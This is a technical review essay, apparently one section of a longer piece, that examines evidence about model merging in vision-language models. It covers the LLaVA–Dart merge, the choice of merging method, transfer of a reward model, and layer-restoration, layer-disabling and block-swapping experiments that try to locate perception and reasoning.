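Chen and colleagues think the merge transferred chain-of-thought reasoning, the practice of writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. To test this, they sorted the MathVista questions by task and skill, and compared the length of LLaVA's answers before and after merging with Dart. Across these groups, accuracy rose almost in proportion to the relative increase in length. Answers to geometry and algebra questions grew to more than 2.5 times their original length and became more accurate. Answers about figures and photographs stayed about as long as before and became slightly less accurate.

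The comparison is between groups of questions, so it can't show whether the answers that got longer were the ones that became correct. Longer answers also aren't reliably better. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found no link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy in the Qwen3-VL models. On questions that the 8-billion-weight version answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, its reasoning was 22% longer than average.

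Even if the longer answers did cause the gain, the donor may have improved the derivations themselves, or it may have given LLaVA a habit of writing out steps that let it use mathematical skill it already had. Only the first would be a transfer of reasoning in the usual sense. To tell which happened, one would have to make the unmerged model write out steps too and see whether the merged model still did better. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison, but two other groups have run similar ones.

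*Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a model with the same architecture as LLaVA-NeXT 8B but separately trained weights. The model scored 37.3% on MathVista when asked for a short answer, almost the same as Chen and colleagues' baseline. When asked to reason first, it scored 25.3%, and it sometimes refused to answer or gave its answer before the explanation. After fine-tuning on only 450 examples of the desired formats, 50 from each of nine datasets, it scored 39.3% with short answers and 40.3% with written reasoning.

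Training on 450 examples of the format thus raised the score by 15 points when the model had to reason in writing. That left it 3 points above the original short-answer score, whereas merging with Dart-Prop raised overall MathVista accuracy by 0.6 points. The comparison is loose, because the two groups evaluated different weights and a few of the examples contained mathematics. Still, a change in answering habit is a serious candidate explanation for the merge's gains. Written reasoning also lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on tasks that mostly require reading, from 75.7% to 67.0% on scanned documents and from 68.2% to 62.2% on text in photographs. Writing out steps can therefore produce something like the merge's pattern of gains and losses without any donor model.

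Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a reason for such losses in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* They found that as a model's reasoning gets longer, it can use the image less and less, and then fail at basic recognition. This probably does not explain LLaVA's loss on general questions, because its answers to questions about figures and photographs hardly got longer.

The other comparison holds the prompt constant. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, merged DeepThought-8B, a text-only reasoning model, into the same LLaVA model that Chen and colleagues used. They asked for step-by-step answers both before and after the merge. Adding the donor's task vector raised MathVista from 29.0% to 31.4%, MathVerse from 10.7% to 11.4% and MathVision from 9.5% to 10.9%. Accuracy on text in photographs stayed at 61.2%. So some gain remains when both models are asked for steps, but they may not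 follow that request equally well. The unmerged model's MathVista score was well below the 37.4% that Chen and colleagues measured. If it handled the request as badly as the model in the 450-example study, a donor could raise its scores just by making it comply.

The logic donor's results also cast doubt on whether mathematical skill itself was transferred. This donor raised LLaVA's overall MathVerse score by 3.4 points, nearly as much as Dart-Prop's 3.6, although its extra training was in logic. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning generalises across domains, but a habit of writing out steps would generalise in the same way. On MathVision, the logic donor lowered accuracy by 2.6 points while both Dart donors raised it, so the content of the donor's training may matter more on harder problems.

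### The choice of merging method

Chen and colleagues repeated the Dart-Prop merge with TIES, DARE and a form of layer swapping. TIES removes the small entries from each task vector and, where the vectors disagree in sign, keeps only the entries with the dominant sign. DARE removes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. It can be applied before either linear merging or TIES.

| Method | MathVerse, text-dominant | MathVision | Vision coefficient | Reasoning coefficient |
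|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 25.9 | 13.8 | – | – |
| TIES | 31.4 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Linear | 30.7 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer swapping, five layers | 29.6 | 15.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 22.7 | 17.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| DARE with linear merging | 21.7 | 17.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Linear merging raised text-dominant accuracy almost 5 points above that of the unmerged model, while both versions of DARE lowered it. The group's conclusion that the methods perform about equally well may hold for an average of the two benchmarks, but not for each one. Someone who had tried only DARE would have concluded that the donor damages reasoning on text-heavy problems, and might have looked for the layers responsible.

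DARE's advantage on MathVision is less certain. Every MathVision score in the paper is, to within rounding, a multiple of 1/304, which suggests that the group used the benchmark's reduced set of 304 questions. If so, linear merging answered three more questions correctly, and DARE eleven or twelve more. The 9-point gap between the two linear variants on text-dominant problems is much too large to dismiss as a difference of a few questions. But the DARE merges also used a donor coefficient twice as large, so the gap does not isolate the effect of DARE.

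Huang and colleagues found that the merging method and coefficient both matter in newer models. They merged Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SmallThinker-3B, a text-only reasoning model. Simply adding the donor's task vector with a coefficient of 0.2 raised MathVerse accuracy from 25.5% to 28.0%, DARE raised it to 27.1%, and TIES lowered it to 17.8%. When they merged Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a donor distilled from DeepSeek-R1, increasing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.15 cut MathVista accuracy from 65.4% to 32.9%. A gain or loss therefore reflects a particular combination of donor, method and coefficient, and an experimenter would want to see it under several methods before attributing it to the parents' abilities.

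### Transferring a preference model

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged a reward model into a vision-language model. A reward model reads a question and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. The merged model also writes no text, so a habit of writing out steps cannot explain any transfer. The reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM, was trained on preferences between pieces of text, and it shares an ancestor, Llama 3.1 8B, with the vision-language model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The group merged the layers that the two models have in common, kept the vision encoder and its adapter, and took the final scoring layer from the reward model. They chose the merging coefficients on 400 examples from a separate dataset, which avoids the advantage that MathVista has in Chen and colleagues'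 study.

The main test, VL-RewardBench, gives the model an image, a request and two responses, and checks whether it prefers the better response. Guessing scores 50%. Both parents scored below that, with Llama 3.2 Vision at 42.9% and the reward model, which was not given the image, at 38.9%. A merged model could therefore beat both parents and still do worse than guessing. Linear merging scored 51.0%, barely above guessing, while the other four methods scored between 56.2% and 59.7%. DARE scored highest, although it had lowered LLaVA's performance on text-dominant problems.

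The largest improvement was on hallucination questions, where the worse response may describe things that are not in the picture. The parents scored 38.4% and 31.4% on these, and the best merged model scored 61.7%. On reasoning questions, the parents scored 56.6% and 54.1%, and the same merged model scored 61.0%. As with InternVL2, a text-only donor helped most where the answer depends on the image.

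When Li and colleagues then removed the image, the best merged model's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. They also had Llama 3.2 Vision write eight answers to each question about text in photographs, and had the merged models pick one. The TIES merge picked a correct answer 64.2% of the time with the image and 40.9% without it, while a random pick was correct 48.2% of the time. This shows that information the vision-language model extracted from the image reached the scoring layer taken from the donor, and that the donor's learned preferences could be applied to it.

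The results were different on a third test, the standard version of MMMU-Pro, which contains difficult questions from many academic subjects. All five merged models did slightly better on it without the image. Li and colleagues suggest that these scores depend more on whether the text is coherent than on visual understanding. A merged model can thus score higher on a benchmark with pictures because of what the donor does with text alone, and removing the image is a simple way to check for this. Chen and colleagues do not report this check for their hybrids.

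### Repairing what visual training damaged

A merge can also raise a mathematics score without a mathematics donor. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared the backbones of three LLaVA models with the original language models on eight text-only benchmarks, to measure how visual training affects skill with text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LLaVA-1.6-Mistral backbone scored 32.8%, compared with 39.5% for the original Mistral. The other two backbones, both based on the language model Vicuna, fell from 20.1% to about 17%.

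All three backbones nevertheless improved on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and the Mistral version's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.2%. Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 60 questions that only the visually trained models had answered correctly, and judged that a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge, such as where cars travel fast, in 60% of them. A vision task vector can therefore contain both knowledge that helps with text tasks and a loss of mathematical skill.

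The group then moved LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's backbone part of the way back towards Mistral, using the trimming step from TIES to select the largest differences. (The printed formula moves the weights away from Mistral, but the text scores at high coefficients match Mistral's almost exactly, so the actual merge must have moved them towards it.) The table gives accuracy in per cent. GQA and MMBench are image tests, with short answers about scenes in GQA and multiple-choice questions in MMBench.

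| Share of Mistral | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.9 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 |

At a share of 0.1, the merged model scored higher on GSM8K than either parent. In the Vicuna versions, the same step recovered only about a point. More surprisingly, a 5% share of a model that had never processed an image raised the MMBench score by almost 26 points. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that questions about images also require language reasoning. But much of the gain may come from better instruction following, such as replying with the letter of an option. The unmerged model scored 40.6%, which is oddly low given that its Vicuna-based counterpart scored 63.0%, and *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* found that merging substantially improves instruction following.

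Answer format may also explain some of the collapse in scores. A score of zero on GQA is worse than blind guessing, since many of its questions are yes-or-no, so the model had probably stopped giving short answers in the form the test accepts. Scores on image benchmarks can therefore rise or fall a lot for reasons other than perception. A later method, *PlaM* (2026), restores language weights only in the late layers, partly to improve the model's use of the image.

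These results make the LLaVA experiments with Dart harder to interpret. Because the two coefficients add up to one, each of those merges added a tenth of the donor's change and also removed a tenth of the visual training. Removing some visual training raised GSM8K by 10 points in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, so part of the gain with Dart might come from that removal. A direct control would merge LLaVA with plain Llama 3 at the same coefficient. Chen and colleagues do not report that merge, but their weaker donors are a rough substitute, since every merge removed the same amount of visual training. MAmmoTH-1, MAmmoTH-2 and Magpie raised LLaVA's score on the mathematical half of MathVista by only 0.0, 0.3 and 0.5 points. Unless these donors did harm that cancelled out a gain from removing visual training, most of Dart-Prop's 3.5-point gain came from Dart-Prop itself. The loss on general questions was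 0.6 points with MAmmoTH-2 and 3.0 with Dart-Prop, so most of Dart-Prop's loss probably also comes from what it added rather than from the visual training removed.

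## Putting layers back one at a time

The merged LLaVA's benchmark scores are not enough to identify which layers are responsible for the merge's effect, so Chen and colleagues overwrote parts of the backbone one at a time and measured how accuracy on MathVista changed. Based on these experiments, they claim that perception sits mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle and late ones.

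LLaVA's backbone has 32 layers, each with an attention module and an MLP. For each hybrid, the group replaced the weights of only one of these 64 modules and did no further training. The paper's text describes replacing the layers "progressively", which could mean that replacements accumulated, but the figure captions describe a separate hybrid for each module. The group scored general and mathematical questions separately, and took a larger drop in score as a sign that the module mattered more.

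| Model altered | Weights put in | General questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Llama 3 | Fall, most in early layers | Rise |
| LLaVA merged with Dart | LLaVA | Change little | Fall, most from about layer 5 on |
| LLaVA | A constant | Fall by up to about 25 points, most in early to middle layers | Fall by up to about 10 points, most in the same layers |
| LLaVA merged with Dart | A constant | Fall, with much the same pattern | Fall at nearly every layer |

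### Undoing visual training

Putting Llama 3's weights back into a module of LLaVA removes everything that visual training changed there. If accuracy then falls, visual training had helped in that module. Accuracy on general questions fell more when the module was in an early layer, so the researchers concluded that the perception LLaVA gained from visual training is mainly in the early layers.

Accuracy on mathematical questions consistently rose. Chen and colleagues infer that visual training improved perception but weakened reasoning. This fits Ratzlaff and colleagues' finding that other LLaVA models got worse at text-only arithmetic.

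Restoring layers requires the right ancestor model. Llama 3 has a base release and an instruction-tuned one, and the paper's list of model files includes neither. The choice matters here, unlike in the linear merge, where the ancestor's weights cancel out. If LLaVA was trained from the instruction-tuned release and the researchers took the replacement weights from the base release, each replacement also removed some instruction tuning.

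### Undoing the merge

The next hybrids started from the merged model and restored LLaVA's own weights one layer at a time, so a drop in score means the merge had helped at that layer. Restoring later layers lowered math scores more than restoring earlier ones, while scores on general questions changed little.

The paper is inconsistent about where the effect begins. The figure caption reports a significant drop from layer 5 onwards, or about 27 of the 32 layers. The text places it in "the later five or more layers", which sounds more like the end of the network. If the caption is right, we learn less about late layers than about the first few, which contributed little to the gain.

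The group's layer-swapping merge gives a rough check, because it left out five layers, which apparently stayed as they were in LLaVA. On text-dominant MathVerse problems, leaving them out removed 23% of the full merge's gain, compared with the 16% expected if the gain were spread evenly over all 32 layers. This result is compatible with a fairly even spread, but it can't show where the gain is located because the paper does not name the five layers.

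### Disabling a module

The hybrids so far all use working weights from a closely related model. Chen and colleagues also disabled modules by setting every weight to 1/N, where N is the first dimension of the weight matrix. When they did this in LLaVA, early to middle layers mattered most for both kinds of question. Their explanation is that these layers handle perception, and a model can't solve a problem about a picture it has misread.

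Disabling almost any layer reduced math performance more after the merge than before it. Chen and colleagues conclude that merging brought reasoning ability into nearly all the layers and hardly changed how perception is distributed.

### Why restoring and disabling disagree

Restoring layers seems to locate mathematical ability from the fifth layer on, while disabling layers locates it in the early to middle layers. Both results can be correct because the two methods measure different things.

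In the two-weight network described earlier, the output is w2 × w1 × input, and vision tuning raises w1 from 1 to 2 while leaving w2 at 1. Restoring layer 2 to its ancestor's weight leaves the output unchanged, because tuning did not change w2. The network still needs layer 2, since setting w2 to zero makes the output zero.

Restoration measures where training or merging made a difference, given the weights everywhere else, while disabling measures what the finished model needs. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) drew the same distinction for networks trained from scratch, by either resetting one layer to its weights from earlier in training or giving it fresh random weights. According to the summary in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), the later layers of image classifiers had often changed a lot during training, but many still worked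 after a reset to early checkpoints, or even to their starting weights. So a large weight change is not good evidence that the change matters.

Neither method shows where LLaVA reasons. Both models have whatever reasoning gave LLaVA its original 25.4% on the mathematical questions, so exchanging weights between them mostly tests the source of the 3.5 points that merging with Dart-Prop added. Disabling a module can affect that original reasoning, but the model can also need the module for other reasons, such as carrying facts from the image to the question or keeping sentences grammatical.

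### How much there is to locate

Those 3.5 points amount to about 19 answers. If the 64 modules contributed equally and independently, restoring one would lower the score by 0.3 of an answer, which no benchmark of this size could detect. A visible fall therefore means that a few modules contributed far more than their share, that the module interacts with others, or that chance played a part. If many modules show a fall, the falls also can't be treated as shares of the gain, because fifty falls of one point each would add up to 50 points, and the whole gain is 3.5.

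Results from another merge give an idea of the role of chance in score differences. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, merged vision-language models with text-only models they had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One of their merged versions of Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 43 more of the 1,000 MathVista questions correctly than another, but the two differed on 123 questions. The better version alone was right on 83 of these, and the other on 40.

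Restoring one module is a much smaller intervention. If it changed results at a quarter of that rate, it would affect about 17 of roughly 540 mathematical questions. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the net effect would typically be about four answers, or 0.8 points, which is more than ten times the average module's share. Chen and colleagues tested the significance of their benchmark gains but report no such test for single modules.

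All the hybrids in a set are also compared with the same baseline score. If LLaVA happened to miss a few questions that it could usually answer, almost any small change to its weights would raise its score. The merged model has the opposite problem, because the group chose its merging coefficient by its MathVista score. A score selected for being high is a little more likely to be high by chance, and changing any layer would then tend to lower it. This bias is probably small, but it could still matter because the expected effect of one module is also small.

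The overall gain appears to be real. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* tuned on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest. Adding a DART task vector to a Llama-based LLaVA raised mathematical accuracy from 25.8% to 29.2%, almost exactly the gain Chen and colleagues found. A Mistral-based LLaVA gained only 1.4 points with the same method, and the average gain across nine merging methods and both models was about one point. Restoring layers would be more informative in a merge with a larger effect.

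Testing attention and MLPs separately can understate what each contributes. Ji and colleagues' best merge, which kept only the strongest component of each of the donor's weight changes, raised MathVista accuracy from 75.0% to 81.0%. Accuracy was 79.4% when the MLPs kept their original weights and 78.8% when the attention modules did. These drops of 1.6 and 2.2 points add up to only 3.8 of the 6 points gained, because merging either type of module alone produces most of the improvement.

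### Restoring a layer undoes two changes

There is another problem with restoring LLaVA's weights in the merged model. Write v for the vision task vector and r for the reasoning task vector. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1,

merged = ancestor + 0.9v + 0.1r

LLaVA = ancestor + v

merged − LLaVA = 0.1 × (r − v)

Restoring a module takes out the donor's contribution, 0.1r, and puts back the tenth of the visual training that the merge had removed. In the earlier example of a single weight, LLaVA's value was 0.70 and the merged value was 0.66. Half of that difference came from the donor and half from the weaker visual training.

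Either change could lower the mathematics score. In the experiment with Llama's weights, removing all of a module's visual training raised the score, which is a reason to suspect that restoring this training lowers it. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) also reports that extending a language model to images often weakens its reasoning. So the score might fall when a module returns to LLaVA's weights even if the donor's contribution there did nothing.

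If this explanation is right, the modules where Llama's weights raised mathematics performance most should be the ones where LLaVA's weights lower it most. Chen and colleagues could check this against their existing results. A match would suggest that both experiments are detecting damage from visual training. If the modules differ, the donor is the better explanation.

The merge of LLaVA with plain Llama 3, suggested earlier, is a more direct control. Its weights are ancestor + 0.9v, so it differs from the merged model by exactly 0.1r. The layer experiment would set each module of the merged model in turn to ancestor + 0.9v, which removes the donor's part and leaves the visual part unchanged.

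### Has anyone run the control?

Ji and colleagues ran a version of it on the whole backbone of Qwen3-VL-8B at once. They separated two changes that an ordinary merge combines: moving the model 5% of the way towards the language model the donor was trained from, and adding 5% of what the donor learned in that training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| 5% towards the starting model | 5% of the donor's training | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMStar |
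|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.0 | 42.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Yes | No | 74.7 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 54.1 |
| No | Yes | 76.1 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 54.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 76.7 | 45.3 | 40.5 | 55.9 |

The move slightly lowered every score without a donor, so a reduction in visual training can't explain the gain. The direction of the donor's change also mattered. When the group replaced the donor's change with random changes of the same size, the MathVista score averaged 74.1% over ten trials.

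The effect of weakening the visual training may also depend on whether the donor's training is present. The same 5% move lowered MathVista by 0.3 points without the donor's training but raised it by 0.6 points with it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but all four benchmarks in the table show the same reversal. If the interaction is real, a control without a donor would not capture the whole effect.

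These results may not apply to LLaVA. Qwen3-VL-8B is a much stronger model, and visual training may have done little harm to its mathematical ability. Ji and colleagues also moved it towards Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, so they removed some of that tuning along with the visual training. They merged a donor of their own into the LLaVA model that Chen and colleagues used. This raised the model's overall MathVista score from 37.4% to 39.1%, but they report no version without the donor.

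Other groups, including Ratzlaff and colleagues, have mixed vision-language models with their original language models without a donor, but they did not test the mixes on MathVista. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) used shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the mixes that favoured the original language model did worse on image benchmarks. Those shares are too large for us to infer much about a reduction of a tenth.

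*PlaM* mixed the original attention weights back into the early, middle, late or all layers of five vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5, doing this in the early layers lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, and by 3.8 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. Doing it in the late layers raised accuracy by 0.6 and 0.3 points. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that LLaVA needs its visual training most in the early layers. But mixing in the middle layers also lowered accuracy, by 1.8 and 5.1 points. In the four Qwen models, mixing in the early layers changed every score measured in per cent by less than a point, so the pattern may be specific to LLaVA.

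The advantage *PlaM* reports for merging late layers also comes partly from tuning. *PlaM* chose the coefficients separately for each model and task, from a range that included leaving the model unchanged. A fully tuned merge could therefore never score below the original, but the early and middle merges often did, so they can't have had the same tuning.

For LLaVA and Dart, the small gains from the weaker donors remain the best evidence that the reduction in visual training contributed little to the total. The reduction could still distort the map of layers, because it could help in some layers and hurt in others, and these effects would nearly cancel in the total.

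### What a constant matrix does

The constant weights have a quite regular effect, although Chen and colleagues describe them as significant noise. A matrix whose entries are all equal has rank one, so every input produces an output in the same direction. For example, a 3×3 matrix with every entry equal to 1/3 turns both (3, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) into (1, 1, 1), because it keeps only the average of each input.

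A disabled module therefore adds the same number to every entry of the residual stream. Later layers were never trained on such a pattern, so the answer may go wrong because those layers malfunction, even if the disabled module wasn't important for the question. How serious this problem is depends on the module's inputs. If their positive and negative entries nearly cancel, the module adds almost nothing, and the replacement has nearly the same effect as deleting it.

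In the group's defence, LLaVA tolerated the same treatment much better in late modules, so a constant matrix alone is evidently not enough to ruin an answer. To test how far the result depends on the constant matrix, one could disable the modules in other ways, such as substituting their average output, drawing fresh random weights or skipping them altogether. If the early layers mattered most under every method, the finding would be much harder to dismiss, though their position in the network might still be responsible.

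### Early damage travels further

An error introduced in layer 3 passes through 29 more layers, while one introduced in layer 30 passes through only two. Later layers may amplify the early error or produce further errors because of it. Disabling an early layer could therefore do more harm even if all 32 layers were equally important. This is a strong objection to the disabling results for LLaVA, where performance on both kinds of question fell most when early to middle layers were disabled.

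This objection is weaker against the restoration results. When Llama's weights went into an early layer, the model got worse at general questions but better at mathematical ones. If the change had only caused damage that spread through the network, both should have got worse. When LLaVA's weights went back into the merged model, the later layers had the larger effect on mathematics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Comparing two kinds of question at the same layer also largely removes the effect of depth, which comparing different layers cannot do.

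That defence doesn't address how much the weights changed in each layer. Visual training may have altered some layers more than others, and restoring a layer that changed more would have a larger effect. A suitable control would add a random change of the same size to each module and subtract its effect.

Late layers can also affect a long answer indirectly, because the model reads its own earlier words as it writes. A small change near the output can alter the first sentence and, through it, everything that follows. Merging with Dart had more than doubled the length of LLaVA's answers on geometry and algebra. If restoring a late layer brought back short answers, mathematics scores would fall even if the derivations took place elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report answer lengths before and after the merge but not for the restored hybrids. Those lengths would help show whether a lower score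 came from shorter answers or from a loss of mathematical skill.

### Fewer points to lose

When Chen and colleagues disabled modules in LLaVA, its accuracy fell by up to 25 points on general questions and up to 10 on mathematical ones. They attribute the difference to LLaVA's weak mathematical reasoning, which makes it less sensitive to damage. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that LLaVA started at 51.7% on general questions and only 25.4% on mathematical ones. If disabling a module halved the model's success at reading images, and both kinds of question depended on that equally, accuracy would fall by about 26 and 13 points.

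Some questions offer a choice of answers, so guessing further limits how far the score can fall. If guessing alone scored 15% on the mathematical questions, a fall of 10 points would mean that the model had lost nearly everything it could lose. The smaller fall in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of where LLaVA reasons.

The merge also raised the starting score, to 28.9% with Dart-Prop. If disabling a module halved accuracy both before and after the merge, the drop would now be 14.5 points instead of 12.7. If disabling it reduced both models to the same level of guessing, the merged model would lose 3.5 points more than the original. Mathematics could therefore appear more sensitive at many layers even if no reasoning had moved into them.

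However, a low baseline can't explain why restoring Llama's weights raised accuracy on mathematics but lowered it on general questions. Nor does it explain why undoing the merge hurt mathematics more than general questions, since mathematics had fewer points to lose. But the claim that merging spread reasoning across all layers needs better evidence. One could test it on questions that both LLaVA and the merged model answer correctly, so that each starts at 100%.

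Longer answers would still complicate that comparison. If a damaged module leaves each step of a derivation correct 95% of the time, a three-step answer comes out right 86% of the time and an eight-step answer 66%. LLaVA writes more steps after the merge, so damage at any layer has more chances to cause an error. To control for this, an experimenter could make the unmerged model write equally long derivations before disabling its layers.

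## Exchanging blocks of layers between models

Restoring one module at a time has only very small effects. Exchanging a third of the network at once should have a larger effect, and there are few enough combinations to test them all. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built hybrid models this way in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* to find out which layers improve when a vision-language model is trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

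Li and colleagues studied three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual-R1. Each starts from the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tunes it on worked examples and then applies RL. The developers released the weights after both stages, so Li and colleagues could exchange layers between a supervised model and the RL model trained from it. This comparison is cleaner than one between LLaVA and a text-only donor, because both models have had visual training and exchanging a block adds or removes only the changes RL made to it. By contrast, restoring a layer in Chen and colleagues' merged model undid two changes at once.

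Li and colleagues conclude that RL mainly refines the middle and late layers. They think this improves reasoning, and the use of visual facts in reasoning, more than perception. Their scores give some support to the claim about middle layers but very little to the claim about late ones.

### Three measures

Average benchmark scores rose at each training stage in all three recipes, but averages can't show whether perception or reasoning improved. The group therefore scored three abilities separately.

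| Measure | Questions | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | General half of MathVista | Right with the picture, wrong with a black image in its place |
| Vision-to-reasoning alignment | Mathematical half of MathVista | Right with the picture, and also right with a black image plus a written description of the picture |
| Reasoning | MATH-500, competition problems in text | Right |

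Training did not steadily improve these scores. For Revisual-R1, the vision score was 38 in the original Qwen model, 40 after supervised training and 35 after RL. For MMR1, the reasoning score fell from 63 to 60 and then rose to 62.

The vision measure excludes questions that a model can answer without the picture, so a model's score can fall because it gets better at guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the pictures, and 15 of those 60 also with a black image. Its vision score is 45. If further training improves its guessing so that it answers 20 of the 60 correctly with a black image, the score falls to 40, although the model reads pictures as well as before. Guessing often works on this benchmark, where Lu and colleagues put random guessing at 18.2% for questions about figures and 26.3% for general visual questions.

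Alignment has a different weakness. Its score should rise if the model simply gets better at mathematics, because a success requires two correct answers to a mathematical problem. So a higher score is not clear evidence that the model has learned to pass visual facts into its reasoning more reliably.

### Swapping visual tokens and skipping layers

Before building hybrids, Li and colleagues tried to locate vision and reasoning in the original Qwen model, whose backbone has 28 layers. To locate vision, they made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects or the word printed on a blank background. While the model processed a question about one image, they replaced the vectors at that image's tokens in one layer with those from the other image. If the answer changed, they inferred that the model was still using the image at that layer. The swaps changed answers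 mainly in the first third of the network for simple recognition, and in the first two thirds for reading words, counting and locating objects.

The interpretation depends on how the vectors are swapped, which the paper and the code notes describe differently. In the paper, the swapped vectors continue through all later layers. A swap at the very start then amounts to giving the model the other picture, so the rate of changed answers has to start high. It falls once the text tokens have collected the relevant image information. The code notes by xirui-li, in *Frankenstein-Analysis*, instead describe a swap in the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that later positions read through attention. If that swap affects only one layer, the rate shows where the reading takes place. Either way, the method mainly detects information moving from image tokens to text tokens. It can miss earlier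 visual processing in the encoder or among the image tokens.

For reasoning, the group skipped one layer at a time by zeroing the outputs of its attention module and MLP, which left the residual stream unchanged. They measured accuracy on the text problems of GSM8K and MATH-500, and it fell most when they skipped late layers.

Skipping a layer is a gentler way to disable it than using constant matrices, as Chen and colleagues did, because skipping adds nothing to the residual stream. Damage that starts in early layers and spreads through the network also cannot explain a result that implicates late layers. But late layers also help turn the model's internal state into words, so skipping one might spoil the wording of an answer without affecting the derivation. Li and colleagues report no control task, such as copying a sentence, to test for this.

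The settings listed for these experiments also limit each answer to 128 tokens, which is fewer than 100 words. Many solutions to competition problems are longer than that, so the test would mostly measure what the model can solve in a few lines.

Li and colleagues located vision with one method and reasoning with another, so some of the difference in depth between the two may come from the methods. When Chen and colleagues used one method for both, the same early to middle layers mattered most. Li and colleagues describe their division of the layers into thirds as a rough frame of reference, and note that a layer can be important under intervention without being the only place where an ability lies.

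### The size and shape of the weight changes

Li and colleagues next measured how much each stage of training changed each layer, using the Frobenius norm of the weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). Both supervised training and RL changed the middle layers most.

Supervised training and RL differed more in the shape of their weight changes. Singular value decomposition splits a weight change into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Values of 10, 1 and 0.1 would mean that one direction accounts for nearly all of the change, while 10, 8 and 6 would mean that several contribute. The group divided each layer's singular values by the largest one and plotted the logarithms of the results. In the middle and late layers, the values fell off more steeply for RL than for supervised training, so RL concentrated its change in fewer directions there.

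A concentrated change isn't necessarily important, and dividing by the largest singular value removes information about its size. The paper's formula also subtracts the "base" weights, and elsewhere the paper uses "base" for the model before both supervised training and RL. If the group applied the formula literally to the RL models, the result would also include changes from supervised training. The code notes describe a comparison between the two stages, so the group may have correctly subtracted the supervised model's weights.

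In all three recipes, the tokens of the model's written reasoning attended more to visual tokens after RL, mainly in the same middle and late layers. This does not show that the weights responsible are in those layers. Attention in layer 20 depends on vectors that layers 0 to 19 have already modified, so a weight change in layer 5 could produce it. Measuring attention in the hybrids would help locate the weights responsible, but Li and colleagues report only the hybrids' accuracy.

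### Eight combinations

To build the hybrids, the group divided the backbone into early (layers 0 to 9), middle (10 to 18) and late (19 to 27) blocks. Each block could come from the supervised model or the RL model, which gives eight combinations, including the two parents. They copied whole layers and did no further training. The table gives scores in per cent, with the recipe names shortened to Open, MMR1 and Revisual.

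| Blocks taken from the RL model | Alignment, Open | Alignment, MMR1 | Alignment, Revisual | Reasoning, Open | Reasoning, MMR1 | Reasoning, Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 46 | 56 | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | 57 | 56 | 56 | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Middle | 58 | 52 | 60 | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Late | 58 | 50 | 58 | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 63 | 50 | 58 | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and late | 55 | 57 | 51 | 73 | 72 | 88 |
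| Middle and late | 59 | 51 | 59 | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All | 61 | 54 | 59 | 78 | 62 | 88 |

(Two of the differences printed beside these scores in the paper are wrong. A rise from 55 to 58 appears as 4 points, and one from 46 to 57 as 13.)

Li and colleagues base their conclusion on the hybrid with middle and late blocks from the RL model. That hybrid beat the supervised model in all three recipes, by 3 to 5 points on alignment and 1 to 4 on reasoning. No other hybrid did so on both measures, but the one with early and middle blocks from the RL model came close, with gains of 8, 4 and 2 points on alignment and 0, 4 and 3 on reasoning. These scores would support a claim about early and middle layers nearly as well.

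The comparison also relies heavily on the supervised models' scores. MMR1's supervised model had the lowest alignment score of its eight combinations, and Revisual's had the lowest reasoning score, so every exchange looks beneficial on those measures. If RL had no effect and each of the six comparisons were a coin toss, a particular hybrid would have a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead in all six. The chance that at least one of the six hybrids would do so is at most about 9%.

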